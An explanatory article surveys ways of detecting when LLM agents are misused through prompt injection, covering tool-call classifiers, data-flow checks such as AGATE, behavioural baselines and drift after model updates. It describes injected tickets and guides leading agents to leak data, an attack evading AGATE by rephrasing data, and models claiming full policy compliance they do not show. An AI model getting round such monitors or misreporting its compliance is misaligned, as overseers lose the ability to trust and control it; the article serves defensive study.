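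The order of the calls mattered less than the LOTL comparison suggests. Zavrak linked each call to the next one and to later calls that reused its results, but the best classifiers on RAS-Eval ignored these links and pooled the text of the calls. The attacks in the dataset mostly changed what the calls contained, so the result is weak evidence about thefts that are recognizable by the order of the calls.

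The results also depend on the sessions. ATBench, a set of 999 sessions, includes prompt injections and uses over 2,000 different tools.

| Sessions | Classifier | Attacked sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| RAS-Eval | Random forest | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| ATBench | XGBoost | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| ATBench | Random forest | 61.3% | 21.1% |

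If one session in 1,000 is an attack, about 1.3% of alerts from the most precise of these are genuine, since (0.001 × 0.927) ÷ (0.001 × 0.927 + 0.999 × 0.071) ≈ 0.013.

Google's retrained classifier for remote-control attacks, which reads host logs, reached 64% in its test. It was trained on a year of real commands, and no published agent detector has had comparable training data. The gap therefore reflects how mature the two kinds of detector are at least as much as which logs they read. Zavrak also cites an earlier agent detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity.

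Attacks that changed only the arguments were the hardest to find. In one run, a classifier that used the links between calls found 87% of the sessions in which both arguments and results were false, but only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the results were genuine. In the support-ticket theft, the database and the mail service also work normally and return true results. The theft's main traces are the wording of the ticket and the choice of customers and recipient.

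Zavrak found two ways such scores can mislead. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, the classifiers without access to contents scored 90% instead of 64%, because they had learned which tools belong to which task. He prevented this on RAS-Eval by using different tasks for training and testing. He could not rule out that the classifiers recognised one model's writing style, since all the attacked sessions came from a single model and the harmless ones from eight.

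His detector needs every call in a session, so it runs only after the session has ended, and he recommends it for audits and investigations. *TrajAD* (2026) instead checks each step as it happens, so that it can halt the agent before the next one. It covers faults such as invented arguments, endless loops and needless actions, which are mostly accidents. General-purpose language models did poorly at spotting these faults, so a company can't rely on a second chatbot to read the log.

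Zavrak's classifiers compare a session with other sessions and don't check whether the agent did what the user asked. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's actions both for risk and for consistency with the user's intent. Aviatrix also suggests checking for that consistency. This check is harder for a support agent than for an assistant with one owner, because the request often comes from a stranger who wrote a ticket.

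### Following data from source to destination

Zhang and colleagues' system, AGATE, checks where the data in a tool call came from. In their example, an agent following a maintenance guide copies the server's password from a local file into a public internet record. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but together they let whoever controls the domain read the password.

The system keeps fingerprints of the text that an agent reads from files, web pages and tool results. When a call would send something across a boundary that the company has defined, fixed code compares the outgoing text with these fingerprints and applies the company's rules. A separate check determines whether anyone authorised the call. An approval covers only the exact arguments that the person saw, so a changed recipient needs a new approval. A statement in a document that someone has approved the action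 does not count as approval.

AGATE decides whether to allow a call before it runs, without using a language model, on any harness that lets other software veto calls. On other harnesses, it can only flag the call. It also works when the attacker is the user, if someone else sets the rules, so it might stop some chains of calls that a comparison with the user's request would pass.

Text matching produces false alarms when an agent has good reason to reuse text. In six of 11 test scenarios with harmless file-processing jobs, AGATE refused at least one call. The sample is tiny, and one refusal doesn't mean the job failed, but these were ordinary tasks. The support agent would have the same problem whenever it quoted a customer's own order back to them, unless the rules took the recipient into account.

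Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack got past AGATE when the agent rewrote the data before sending it. FIDES doesn't have this weakness, because its labels stay attached to information however the model rephrases it. But AGATE can be added to an existing agent, and Zhang and colleagues connected it to three harnesses without changing the harnesses' code.

### How regular an agent's behaviour is

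Detectors that look for unusual behavior work only if the agent has a normal pattern. For people, defenders build this baseline from each person's own history. For example, the security vendor Panther has rules that record 90 days of each administrator's use of stored passwords in Okta, a login service, including the hours and the addresses they connect from. The rules then look for unusual changes in the last seven days.

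System tools can have baselines too. *Establishing a baseline for detecting LOTL attacks in Windows operating systems* (Phillips, 2025) builds one that covers PowerShell and turns it into detection rules. Huntress' *LOLBins* reports that the company's analysts can detect misuse of such tools once they understand an organisation's legitimate use, though Huntress sells that service. People change jobs, hours and habits, so their baselines need to allow for some variation. Windows' own tools are rarely blocked and difficult to monitor, so *Living Off the Land as a Defender* (Store, 2023), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, is about detecting attacks with "flexible baselines".

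Detection rules can allow much less variation in fixed automation. A backup program that connects to the same machines every night has a pattern that an analyst could write down, so a single departure from that pattern deserves an alert.

An agent falls between the two. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 perform 19 tasks ten times each, with identical instructions, simulated tools and the usual amount of randomness in their output. The order of the tools was quite stable, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that all ten runs used the same tools in the same order. The tools' arguments were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.69.

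Vague instructions reduced consistency most. On clear tasks, the consistency scores were 0.89 for the order of the tools and 0.72 for their arguments. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings, they fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The choice of model also affected consistency, mainly in the order of the tools. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences per task, while the other models used between 1.6 and 2.2.

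Together with Zavrak's results, this is a problem for defenders, because the order of an agent's tool calls is the most regular part of its behaviour and an attacker may not need to change it. The arguments to those calls often reveal an attack, but they vary much more in normal use. Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two calls of a run with a reference, since 60% of the differences between runs began there. But in the support-ticket theft, the agent's first two steps are the same as for any other ticket.

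Much of the variation in arguments is harmless, though. Yagubyan found that this variation had no clear effect on whether the agent got the task right, and much of it was wording, such as a date in another format or a differently phrased search. A company could ignore such differences and set baselines only for the arguments that matter. For the support agent, these would be the customer's number and the recipient's address, which should nearly always match the ticket's sender.

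### When the model changes

A baseline also has to stay valid when the model is updated. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, swapped the model under an agent and kept its instructions and memory the same. In 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields with three open-weight models, only some swaps changed the agent's decisions significantly. Every model claimed to follow the policy fully, so a company has to test the new model's behavior instead of relying on its claims.

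A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such changes are not universal. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated an experiment with shopping agents after about two months and found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made much the same choices as before, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more inclined to pick products from the top row of the page.

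Random variation in a model's output can look like the effect of an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests the provider may have silently changed the model. With only one failure, randomness explains the result at least as well. To tell the two apart, a company would have to run the same tasks many times before and after a suspected change.

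*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends that when an agent's model version changes, the company suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and put the agent back to work only after building a new one. Otherwise, the paper argues, the monitor raises false alarms or gives false reassurance because it compares the agent with a model that no longer runs it. But suspending a support agent means that people have to answer its tickets in the meantime, and the rule doesn't help when the provider changes the model without announcing it.

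### One-purpose agents and coding agents

Misuse is easier to detect when an agent has a narrow job. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns which groups of steps stay stable in an agent's work and what conditions they should meet, then flags runs that break these patterns or conditions. One of its test agents sorts patients at a clinic and should follow the same few procedures for each, so a missing or misplaced step suggests something is wrong. TraceAegis did better overall than general language models that judged the same runs. Zavrak notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario, which is reasonable for one clinic agent but much less so for an assistant that takes on any task.

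A coding agent has no such routine. Trent suggests an alert when one suddenly starts using email, calendar or password-storage tools. This could catch a serious theft, but some developers ask coding agents to send a report or set up a login. As in Elastic's keychain case, only the conversation would show whether the developer had asked.

Anthropic's auto mode avoids the problem by asking the user to declare what is normal. According to gu-log, users can list the web domains, code repositories and storage areas that count as internal. By default, only the current repository counts. More than 20 rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside or weakening security. Some routine actions are exempt, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

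These boundaries aren't learned from past behaviour, so they remain valid when the model changes. They are closer to an allowlist than to a baseline, and somebody has to keep them up to date. If a developer starts using a new storage service and forgets to add it, legitimate uploads may be blocked. A developer who adds a whole organisation's storage to save time gives a misled agent more places to put stolen data.
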